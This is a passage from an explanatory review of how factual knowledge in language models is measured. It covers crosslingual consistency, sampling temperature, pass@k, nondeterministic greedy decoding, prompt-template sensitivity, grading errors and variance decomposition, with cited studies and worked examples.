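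Variance and unrecognised names may be parts of the same explanation. A model that only partly recognises a name could still put the right answer first, but by a smaller margin. In another experiment, Piratla and colleagues kept the names in their original form and translated the rest of the question. This closed 60% to 70% of the gap in two Gemini 2.0 models. They don't claim to know what causes the extra variance, but names seem to cause much of it.

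### Where recall fails inside the model

In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can match names across languages. They used 2,619 facts in 17 languages and 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each pair of languages, they asked the model for each fact in both languages and separately had it translate the names of the fact's two entities.

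When the model failed every translation for a fact, it gave the correct answer in both languages less than 10% of the time. Matching names therefore seems almost necessary, but far from sufficient. Gemma 3 12B could translate at least one name in more than 99% of cases, but it was right in both languages in only 64%. Failing to translate any of the names can explain only about 1% of the cases where it was not right in both. That figure understates the role of names, because a model passed if it succeeded in one of four attempts, and it may translate a name on request but not recognise it inside a question.

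Adding the English name in brackets after the original name raised every model's accuracy, but by very different amounts. The increase was from 73% to 76% for Gemma 3 12B and from 43% to 56% for OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mostly on English text.

Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, changed even less of the text. They kept a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" in English and replaced only "Paris" with its name in another language. This changed the models' predictions, and in most models a different script had a larger effect than a different language family. But a shared script isn't essential, since a model with a larger vocabulary, which relied less on overlapping pieces of words, was slightly more consistent across languages.

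The model can also fail when it has to write the answer. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) looked at which words the layers of OLMo 2 7B favoured as it answered a question in Spanish. The later layers ranked "London" highly, but "Londres", the form the question required, stayed far down the list. This is one of two examples they show, so it illustrates a possible failure but doesn't show how common it is.

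*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) uses differences in a model's answers across languages to find the parts of the model that a fact depends on. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The two models tested, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen 3 30B, have about 6,000 experts each. For each question, the researchers looked for experts that the model used more in the languages where it answered correctly than in those where it failed.

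They found an average of about 20 experts per question for GLM and 17 for Qwen. When they switched these off, GLM got 48% of its previously correct answers wrong and Qwen 36%. Switching off the experts found for a different question made only about 7% of the correct answers wrong, so the effect was fairly specific to the fact.

The result shows that answers in several languages can depend on the same few components, which counts against each language having a completely separate store of facts. But the method selects experts that the successful languages share, so it would miss any store that only one language uses. Bandarkar and colleagues also note that these experts may help retrieve a fact without storing it. Brief attempts to make the model use them more often didn't improve its answers, which suggests that when the model fails in a language, something earlier in the process is missing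 too.

The same method worked less well with 11 English wordings of each question, where it spoiled 35% of GLM's correct answers and 18% of Qwen's. GLM gave both right and wrong answers to 76 of 250 questions across the English wordings, compared with 158 across 31 languages. Part of that difference arises because there were more languages than wordings to compare.

### Training and steering

von Rad and colleagues built a dataset of 58,807 facts, each with a multiple-choice question in 12 languages, and used it to compare four training methods:

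- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the correct answer in each language separately.
- DCO trains it to give matching probabilities to the same answers in different languages.
- CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as a guide for the other languages.
- Their version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards each correct answer and adds a bonus if all 12 languages are right.

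They trained OLMo 2 7B, which learned mainly from English, and the more multilingual Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the share of new multiple-choice questions that each model got right in all 12 languages. It also gives each model's accuracy on open questions from another dataset in seven of the training languages. The first row is in percent, and the others show the change in percentage points.

| Training | OLMo, right in all 12 | Qwen, right in all 12 | OLMo, open questions | Qwen, open questions |
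|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 47.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +4.7 | +6.5 | +6.3 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +2.6 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | +0.2 | +2.4 | +8.4 | +9.4 |

No method was best at everything. DCO improved consistency more than the other methods when the model could choose from a list, but it didn't help Qwen on open questions. On those questions, GRPO gave Qwen the largest gain, and CM-Align gave OLMo the largest, perhaps because English is a good guide for a model trained mainly on English. Training either model further on translated texts before applying any of these methods made its open answers worse.

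GRPO also raised OLMo's accuracy on open questions from 13.3% to 19.2% in ten languages not used in the training. von Rad and colleagues conclude that inconsistency comes more from unreliable access to facts than from missing facts. This is plausible, but not all of the gain came from better transfer between languages. OLMo's accuracy in English rose by about 11 points, more than in Japanese or Chinese. The test allowed only ten tokens per answer, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer briefly.

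Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Telling the model to take the perspective of someone from the target culture moved its answers closer to those it gives in the target language in eight of nine comparisons. Changing its internal activations also worked in eight, and training small add-ons worked in all nine. But Manev rates the simple instruction best overall, because it carried over better to new questions and posed less risk to the model's answers about ordinary facts.

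The experiment suggests that the model can produce both answers and that the language of the prompt affects which one it gives. However, many of the questions had several valid answers, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships. The languages differed most on questions about occupation and least on capitals. When a question has several valid answers, giving different ones in English and Bulgarian isn't necessarily a mistake, and making them match doesn't make the model more accurate. The finding may not apply to the obscure facts in ECLeKTic, which have one correct answer.

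### Knowing a fact "in" a language

It now looks unlikely that models generally keep a separate store of facts for each language, since small hints and training on unrelated text both recover some of the answers that a model gives in one language but not in another. Some rare facts could still be stored separately. If the name of Brad Pitt's dubbing actor were one of them, it would be literally true that a model knows it in German but not in Korean.

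If the problem is an unrecognised name, the model has learned the fact but can use it only when the question contains a familiar form of the name. A person who has read a lot about Peking might fail a question about Beijing, but it would be misleading to say that this person knows Chinese history in one language and not another.

If the error is unbiased, the model's most likely answer is the same in every language, and only its probability changes. In the Oasis example, the Boardwalk then has a probability of 0.64 in English and 0.44 in Hebrew. The model knows the fact only in English if knowing requires more than half of the samples to be correct, but it knows the fact in both languages if the correct answer only has to be more likely than any wrong one. If the error is biased, the model doesn't know the fact in Hebrew by either definition.

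An experimenter can't tell from a single wrong reply in Hebrew which of these is the case. Twenty more samples would usually show whether the Boardwalk is still the most common answer. If it isn't, asking again with "Oasis" in Latin letters would show whether the model had failed to recognise the name.

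## Sampling temperature and repeated sampling

Repeated samples are informative only if the answers can vary, and the temperature controls how much they do. The decoder divides the model's score $s_i$ for each possible next token $i$ by the temperature $T$, then turns the results into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$, the formula gives the model's unadjusted probabilities. Lowering the temperature increases the differences between scores, and raising it reduces them. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$ because it would divide by zero, but the top token's probability approaches one as $T$ approaches zero, so temperature zero means greedy decoding.

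### The same scores under different rules

Suppose an experimenter asks where Oasis played their first gig, and the model gives the Haçienda a score of 2.0, the Boardwalk 1.5 and the Roadhouse 0. For simplicity, we assume each name is a single token and ignore all other tokens. The table gives the probability that the model passes under four rules.

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy answer is correct | 0 | 0 |
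| One sample is correct | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| At least six of ten samples are correct | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| At least one of ten samples is correct | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The model's scores are the same in every case, but an experimenter who uses greedy decoding will always conclude that the model doesn't know the fact, while one who accepts one correct answer in ten samples will almost always conclude that it does. The choice of rule matters far more here than the choice between these two temperatures.

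For longer answers, temperature can also change which answer is most common, because the decoder applies it to one token at a time. In the first invented example about the Boardwalk, "Oasis" is the most common reply at $T = 1$, at 40%, while "The Stone Roses" gets about 23%. At $T = 0.2$, "The Stone Roses" rises to about 59% and "Oasis" falls to 36%, because "The" is the most likely first token.

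### Success in any of k attempts

The last rule in the table has a standard name, pass@k. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to evaluate models that write code. If a model has a probability $p$ of succeeding in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

In practice $p$ is unknown, so the experimenter draws $n$ samples, counts the $c$ correct ones, and works out how often a random group of $k$ would include at least one of them:

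$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If three of ten samples are correct, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is about 0.92.

A programmer can run ten candidate programs through a set of tests and keep one that works, but someone with ten different answers to a factual question can't tell which is right without looking it up. Pass@k counts a question as correct if any of k sampled answers is right, so for facts it may greatly overstate what a user can learn from the model.

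Giving a model credit for at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts also rewards guessing. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a very large $k$ gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck, and recommends values between 2 and 32. For factual questions, even ten attempts can be too many. A model that guesses at random has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten if there are two plausible answers, 89% if there are five, and 1% if there are a thousand. One success in ten is therefore decent evidence of knowledge when the question is who wrote an obscure book, but almost none when the question is true-or-false.

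Requiring more successes removes most of these guesses. With five options, a random guesser is right at least six times in ten only 0.6% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is about one in ten million (*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, 2025). Both figures assume that the guesses are independent, so they don't apply to a model that always makes the same guess.

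Failing all $k$ attempts doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, ten samples will all miss it about 90% of the time. *Inside-Out* found correct answers that a model ranked highly but never produced in 1,000 samples.

### Stable averages and changing answers

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested closed-book recall on 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which sources disagree. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. A reply counts as complete if it gives every verified answer and nothing false, and as failed if it gives no verified answer or includes a false one. The study compared temperatures 0 and 1 for four models and changed nothing else. The results are in percent.

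| Model | Complete, T = 0 | Complete, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 15.8 | 16.0 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 20.9 | 20.7 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 22.5 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 24.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.3 | 11.8 | 30.4 | 29.5 |

Complete recall changed by less than half a point for every model between temperatures 0 and 1, and McNemar tests showed no significant difference (all p ≥ 0.53). These tests compare the number of questions a model answered completely only at temperature 0 with the number it answered completely only at temperature 1, so they would also show no significant difference if a hundred questions changed in each direction.

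The p-values in fact imply that quite a few answers changed. Gemma gave five fewer complete answers at temperature zero. If those five had been the only changes, the p-value would have been about 0.06. For it to reach 0.53, around 40 questions must have switched in one direction or the other, out of only about 125 that Gemma answered completely in either run. (Temperature may not have caused all of these changes, because two runs at $T = 1$ would also differ.)

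A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows how this can happen. Greedy decoding gets 50 right. At $T = 1$, the model still gets 40 of those right every time, but gets the other ten right only 60% of the time. Of the 50 questions that greedy decoding got wrong, the model gets ten right 40% of the time and the rest never. The expected score at $T = 1$ is still 40 + 6 + 4 = 50, but on average four correct answers become wrong and four wrong ones become correct. Two separate runs at $T = 1$ would disagree on about ten questions.

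The balance is not guaranteed. If the wrong answers on the second group of ten had competed with many alternatives, the correct one might appear only 10% of the time, and the score would fall to 47. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) drew ten samples per question at each temperature and found that factual accuracy fell for every model and dataset as the temperature rose. Small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model held up better. Small models probably have more facts for which the correct answer is only slightly more likely than the alternatives, so their accuracy falls more when the decoder doesn't always choose the most likely answer.

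Some of the accuracy that models lose at high temperatures comes from failing to give an answer rather than from getting facts wrong. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open-weight models. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and the others lost at most ten. The lost accuracy came from replies that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. An evaluator who marks these replies wrong would be measuring the model's failure to finish, even if it could have recalled the facts.

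Two studies of other tasks also found that temperature can have effects that the average doesn't show. In *ClosureBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from incomplete information, overall accuracy changed by less than one point for four models between temperatures 0 and 1, but DeepSeek Pro lost 16 points on cases that switch the assumption about what is missing. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested answers based on supplied documents at four temperatures. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations tested, but with shorter documents the typical difference between the best and worst temperatures was only about two points.

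### A wrong year every time

Piratla and colleagues give two examples in which temperature zero made a wrong answer look certain. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, the subject of an article found only in the Hindi Wikipedia, was established. The correct year is 1992. The model always answered 1986 at temperature zero, while at the default temperature its answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. They also asked when Lake Fucino was declared drained, which was in 1878. The model always answered 1870 at temperature zero, while at temperature 1 its answers averaged 1875, with a spread of five years.

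Piratla and colleagues suggest that the lower temperature changes the tokens before the answer, which then lead to a different year. This happens in the "Stone Roses" example. A model that reasons before answering has many more tokens that can change. The two questions are presented as illustrations, so they don't show how often temperature zero has this effect.

The averages make the default setting look more accurate than a user would find it. If the replies about Kreeda Bharti followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.4 years, only about 5% would give the correct year, 1992. A model that had learned only that the organisation dates from around 1990 would produce a similar pattern, so the model seems to know the period but not the year. Greedy decoding hides this partial knowledge. Pass@10 exaggerates it, because at least one of ten samples would say 1992 nearly 40% of the time.

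### Which facts depend on the sampling strategy

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how the chance of success on individual questions changes with temperature. They tested four models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

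Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. In the first, the model always succeeds at temperature zero and does worse as the temperature rises. In the second, it always fails at zero, improves up to a single peak, and then gets worse. The invented question with three clubs follows the second pattern: the Boardwalk's probability rises from 0 to a peak of 0.36 at a temperature of about 1.8. Many of the easier questions with this pattern peak just above zero. The greedy result is especially misleading for these, because a little randomness is enough to move the model away from its wrong answer.

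Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness $H$ as the number of attempts a model needs for a 63% chance of at least one success. (The exact figure is $1 - 1/e$, which makes the formulas simple.) If the chance of success in one attempt is $P$, then

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln(1-P)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass@}K = 1 - e^{-K/H}.$$

At $T = 1$, the question with three clubs has a hardness of 2.3. The gain from a little more sampling is the slope of the second formula, $e^{-K/H}/H$. For a fixed number of samples $K$, the gain is largest when $H = K$. Orly and colleagues call this the Goldilocks effect, because extra samples help less on questions that are much easier, which are almost always solved anyway, or much harder, which are almost never solved.

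The same reasoning applies to anything that changes $P$, including temperature. Suppose an experimenter draws ten samples and finds a temperature that raises every question's single-attempt chance by a fifth:

| Chance in one attempt | pass@10 before | pass@10 after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 60% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.1 points |
| 10% → 12% | 65.1% | 72.1% | 7.0 points |
| 0.1% → 0.12% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points |

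The middle question has a hardness of about 9.5, close to the number of samples, and nearly all of the improvement comes from questions like it. The effect falls off gradually, so questions across a roughly twentyfold range of hardness still contribute substantially.

In a test of knowledge, drawing more samples therefore changes which facts the score depends on. The sampling strategy matters most for facts that the model gives about 63% of the time with one sample, but about 1% of the time with 100 samples, where a different temperature may work best. Orly and colleagues found that the best possible mix of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% at some numbers of samples. Most of this advantage disappeared compared with a single temperature chosen to suit the number of samples.

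The Goldilocks effect follows from the formula for pass@k, so it applies to factual questions as well. The two temperature patterns come from experiments on other tasks, and factual recall could behave differently.

### Why temperature zero doesn't always repeat

In theory, greedy decoding gives the same reply every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

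This alone wouldn't cause variation if the computer always added the numbers in the same order. But companies process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order. *The Token Not Taken* describes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the calculation can give the same result every time for a given batch, but a different result when the same request is processed in another batch. Users can't control the batch size because it depends on how many other people are sending requests.

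The rounding differences are tiny, but according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), they can change the chosen token when the two highest scores are nearly equal. In the example with three clubs, rounding would never close the gap between 2.0 and 1.5. Once one token changes, the model computes every later token from a different text. Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation, because a small numerical difference can send a token through different experts.

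*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) measured the variation in thousands of replies that OpenAI's models generated with a fixed seed, the number that determines the random draws. The replies still differed, but only rarely and at a few token positions.

Rare differences can add up in long replies. If one token in 10,000 changed between runs (an invented rate), a five-token answer would almost always repeat exactly, but 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer would differ somewhere about 18% of the time. Many of those differences would not change the final answer.

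Companies can prevent the variation by fixing the order of calculations, but this slows the model down. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a test in which a deterministic mode cut the speed of Llama 3 models by up to 52%. Google Cloud tells users in *Content generation parameters* to expect mostly deterministic replies at temperature zero, with a small amount of variation.

### Models without a temperature setting

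Many current models no longer let users choose the temperature at all:

- **Anthropic:** Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature out of their requests, and some values return an error. Any value other than the default also returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, according to Anthropic. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show.
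- **Google:** In July, Google (2026) deprecated the temperature setting for its Gemini models. On Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the system ignores custom values.
- **OpenAI:** In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer posted an error message saying that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1.
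- **Moonshot AI:** On its own service, Moonshot AI doesn't let users change the temperature of Kimi K2.6.

Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own computers can still choose any temperature. For the models above, they have to use the default temperature and draw several samples, which at least measures what an ordinary user would get. The most common of many samples shows which answer the model gives most often, but this may differ from the greedy answer, so the results aren't directly comparable with older tests at temperature zero.

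Evaluators may not notice when a temperature setting is ignored. Pan and colleagues report running the commercial models in their main test, including Claude Opus 4.8, at temperature zero. Anthropic's service rejects that value for this model, so an intermediary may have dropped the setting, in which case the replies were sampled at the default temperature. Their comparison of four other models suggests that the difference would barely change the average score, but it could easily change whether a model appears to know a particular fact. An evaluator can check by sending a borderline question 20 times at temperature zero. If the answers vary as much as they do at the default, the setting is probably having no effect.

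## How much of the instability comes from the measurement

The prompt template is the text around the question, such as an instruction to answer in one word or to give the letter of an option. Like the temperature, it can change while the question stays the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, which found that formatting choices alone could shift accuracy by 76 percentage points. In 2024, a large study by Mizrahi and colleagues also found significant differences between versions of the same instructions. Later work suggests that much of this instability came from how experimenters scored the answers.

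### Rigid scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Google's Gemma 2 9B, and three were commercial, including GPT-4.1-mini. All used greedy decoding. On five of the benchmarks, Hua and colleagues compared a rigid scoring rule with an LLM grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

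For multiple-choice questions, the rigid rule takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, without having the model write an answer. This can go badly wrong if the template asks for other words before the choice. One of the 12 templates asks the model to reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. The most likely next word is then "I", so the probabilities of the options at that point may be a poor guide to which one the model would choose.

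On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the rigid rule ranged from 25%, which is what random guessing among four options would get, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points. It fell to 0.5 percentage points when the LLM grader read written answers instead.

Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For the first three benchmarks in the table, both correlations cover only the four open models. The last column comes from a separate check by human graders.

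| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, LLM grader | Questions with the same human verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
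| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

The scoring rule for MATH recognises equivalent expressions, and it gave rankings as stable as the LLM grader's, so the problem seems to be rigid scoring rules rather than the lack of an LLM grader. The result isn't limited to newer models. For Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, the LLM grader reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

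Messing found a similar problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Average accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt templates. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off, so Messing excluded it. Counting the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance in the average score from 2.7% to 70%.

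Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. This is convincing for the large swings on ARC-Challenge, but less so for GPQA. Their main GPQA figure under the LLM grader is a rank correlation of 0.90, which includes the three commercial models that the rigid rule could not score. For the four models that both methods could score, the correlation under the LLM grader is only 0.50.

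### What the human graders found

For the last column of the table, three students graded Gemma 2's replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template for 48% of questions, which is a lot given that the study attributes most of the instability to scoring.

The 88% agreement on SimpleQA is also less reassuring than it looks, because a model that always fails a question is perfectly consistent. The students graded GPT-4.1-mini, which Faghih and colleagues found to be right on about 16% of SimpleQA questions. If its accuracy on the 50 questions was similar, the 12% with mixed results would make up roughly 45% to 70% of all the questions it ever answered correctly. (With only 50 questions, 12% is six questions, so this is a rough estimate.)

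Hua and colleagues' results and those of paraphrase studies can both be right, because Hua and colleagues changed the instructions, while paraphrase studies change the question. For SimpleQA, most of their templates just put a sentence in front of the question, such as "Put your analytical lens on and dive into the inquiry below." A model could easily give the same answer with or without that sentence, but a different one when "first gig" in the question becomes "first concert".

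When Faghih and colleagues reworded SimpleQA questions, GPT-4.1-mini's replies received more than one label for 18% of the questions, compared with 12% in the human check. The two rates may be closer than that, because the 18% includes switches between a wrong answer and "I don't know", which the students would have marked as wrong both times.

### Changed meanings and grading errors

In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) used two small models to write nine variations of each of 11,469 questions. One original question was "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?", and a variation asked for the "geographical location" instead. Llama 3.1 correctly answered Khartoum to the original, but answered "Sudan's confluence" to the variation. Razavi and colleagues present this as a failure caused by a slight change of wording,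 but a confluence is a geographical location, so the model may have answered a different question.

Another of their examples is a fairer test. Both versions ask for the actor who played Newman in "Seinfeld", and the reworded one explicitly asks for his name. The model answered "Wayne Knight" to the original and "Jerry Seinfeld co-star" to the rewording, which is a real failure to answer the question. An automatic comparison with the reference answer counts this example and the earlier one the same way.

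An easy way to find faulty questions is to look for those that every strong model fails. Calderon and colleagues inspected 237 facts for which four leading models all failed at least one of the questions, and removed 43. This method would miss a faulty paraphrase that one model happened to answer as intended.

Grading errors can also look like sensitivity to wording. If a grader misjudges 1% of replies at random, a question with 12 replies has an 11% chance of at least one grading error. If an LLM had graded the 12 templates on SimpleQA, errors at this rate could account for nearly all of the disagreement. Real errors are probably not random. A template that encourages explanation produces longer replies, with more extra claims that the grader could mark wrong, so its score could fall even if the model gives the right answer every time.

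The grader's prompt also matters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two LLM judges evaluated ten questions 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts. Switching prompts changed how often a judge contradicted itself and, for several questions, reversed its majority verdict. The effect was strongest for questions that were already borderline. Matching a short answer to a reference should leave fewer borderline cases.

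Messing found that the effect of measurement depends heavily on the task. On a safety benchmark, where judges decide whether a reply is acceptable, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. The choice of grader probably matters much less for factual questions.

### The same question asked twice

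Even with perfect paraphrases and a perfect grader, some verdicts would change by chance. Suppose a model names the Boardwalk in exactly half of its replies. An experimenter draws eight samples and counts the fact as known if more than half are correct. The chance of at least five correct replies is

$$\frac{56+28+8+1}{256} \approx 0.363.$$

If the experimenter repeats the test with the identical question, the probability that one run passes and the other fails is 2 × 0.363 × 0.637, or about 46%. An experimenter who had changed the wording between runs could easily blame the wording for the difference.

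| Chance that a reply is correct | Chance that two runs of eight disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 46% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 70% | 31% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 1% |

(The figure for 60% is slightly higher than for 50% because four correct replies out of eight count as a failure.)

More samples help only if the true rate is clearly above or below the threshold. At a true rate of 60%, drawing 32 samples instead of eight reduces the disagreement from 48% to 28%. At exactly 50%, which is the threshold, the disagreement rises slightly, to 49%, because the two verdicts are almost equally likely.

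### How stable averages can hide changing answers

To separate these effects, we can split the result of a single reply into parts. Let $Y_{ijr}$ be 1 if reply $r$ to question $i$ in wording $j$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$Y_{ijr} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average accuracy, $a_i$ is how much easier question $i$ is than average, and $b_j$ is how much wording $j$ helps across all questions. The interaction $c_{ij}$ is how much this wording helps or hurts on this question in particular, and $e_{ijr}$ is the luck of the draw. If these parts are unrelated, their variances add up:

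$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \sigma^2_{\text{question}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}} + \sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}.$$

This is a simplified version of Messing's model, which also has terms for the judge and the temperature. It applies most directly to templates, because the same template can work for every question. If each question has its own paraphrases, $b_j$ has no clear meaning unless the paraphrases share a style, such as conversational English.

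Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions in two wordings. Model 1 always gets 40 right in both wordings, 40 wrong in both, ten right only in the first, and ten right only in the second. Model 2 always gets 30 right and 30 wrong in both wordings, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time in either wording.

| | Question | Wording | Interaction | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
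| Model 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

With one reply per wording, both models score about 50% on each wording, and about 20 of each model's answers change between right and wrong. But the wording causes all of the changes in Model 1 and none in Model 2. The experimenter would need to repeat at least one wording to tell the models apart.

In both cases the changes cancel out in the average. This explains how Calderon and colleagues could find no significant effect of phrasing while Faghih and colleagues found many changed answers. Suppose a fifth of the 2,150 facts in WikiProfile, or 430, changed between right and wrong when the phrasing changed, and each change was equally likely to go in either direction. Gains and losses would typically differ by about 21 facts (the square root of 430), which would move the average by only one percentage point.

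The same distinction, between individual answers and average scores, resolves an apparent conflict over MMLU. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than half of the variance to changes in the prompt, while Messing attributes only 2.7%. The *Brittlebench* figure describes individual answers, so it includes every interaction between a question and a prompt. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so their figure includes sampling noise, and they call it an upper bound. Messing's figure describes the average score over 200 questions, in which most of the interactions cancel out. The prompts differed too, since *Brittlebench* added typos and stray punctuation as well as paraphrases.

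Their paraphrases had little effect on average accuracy for seven of the eight models. Even the worst type of paraphrase lowered it by no more than 1.2 points, averaged over six benchmarks. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost up to 5.7 points. Typos and spacing errors lowered every model's accuracy by between 6 and 10 points, so the effects of changes that preserve a prompt's meaning don't always cancel out in the average.

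### Near-ties in greedy decoding

Greedy decoding removes nearly all of the sampling variance. But when two answers are almost tied, as in the first Boardwalk example, a slight change of wording can take greedy decoding from always wrong to always right, while the share of sampled answers that are correct barely changes.

Part of what looked like sampling noise therefore becomes an interaction between question and wording. The wording did cause the change, so the change is neither a grading error nor pure chance. But almost any other small change might have had the same effect, so the result is stronger evidence of a near-tie between answers than of anything specific to the wording. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, similarly warns that fixing the random seed or lowering the temperature is a brittle way to reduce noise, because it works only for exactly the same model.

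Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, found evidence for this explanation. They tested eight models with 12 templates and greedy decoding, and the models were more consistent when they were more confident in the correct answer. Near-ties may also explain why Gemma 2 changed so many answers on GPQA. It is a small model and the questions are very hard, so for many of them it probably has no strong preference among the options.

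In the *ProSA* experiments, adding one worked example to the prompt made models noticeably more consistent, even when it barely improved their accuracy. Additional examples helped less. An example shows the model what form the answer should take, which may reduce the template's effect on the reply.

### Measuring the baseline

An experimenter who wants to know whether wording matters should first measure how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $p_1$ in one wording and $p_2$ in another. The chance that one reply is right and the other wrong is

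$$D_{\text{different}} = p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$$

for replies to different wordings, and on average

$$D_{\text{same}} = p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$$

for two replies to the same wording. The difference between them is $(p_1-p_2)^2$, so it is zero when the wording has no effect.

In the invented Oasis data, the model named the club in 90% of replies to "At which club did Oasis play their first gig?" and 60% of replies to "Which venue hosted the first Oasis concert?" If these are its true rates, two replies to different wordings will disagree 42% of the time. But two replies to the same wording will disagree 33% of the time on average, so changing the wording adds only nine percentage points.

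Two replies to each of two wordings are enough to estimate the average excess across a whole benchmark. For a single fact, an experimenter would need about 32 replies per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 60%, according to the standard formula.

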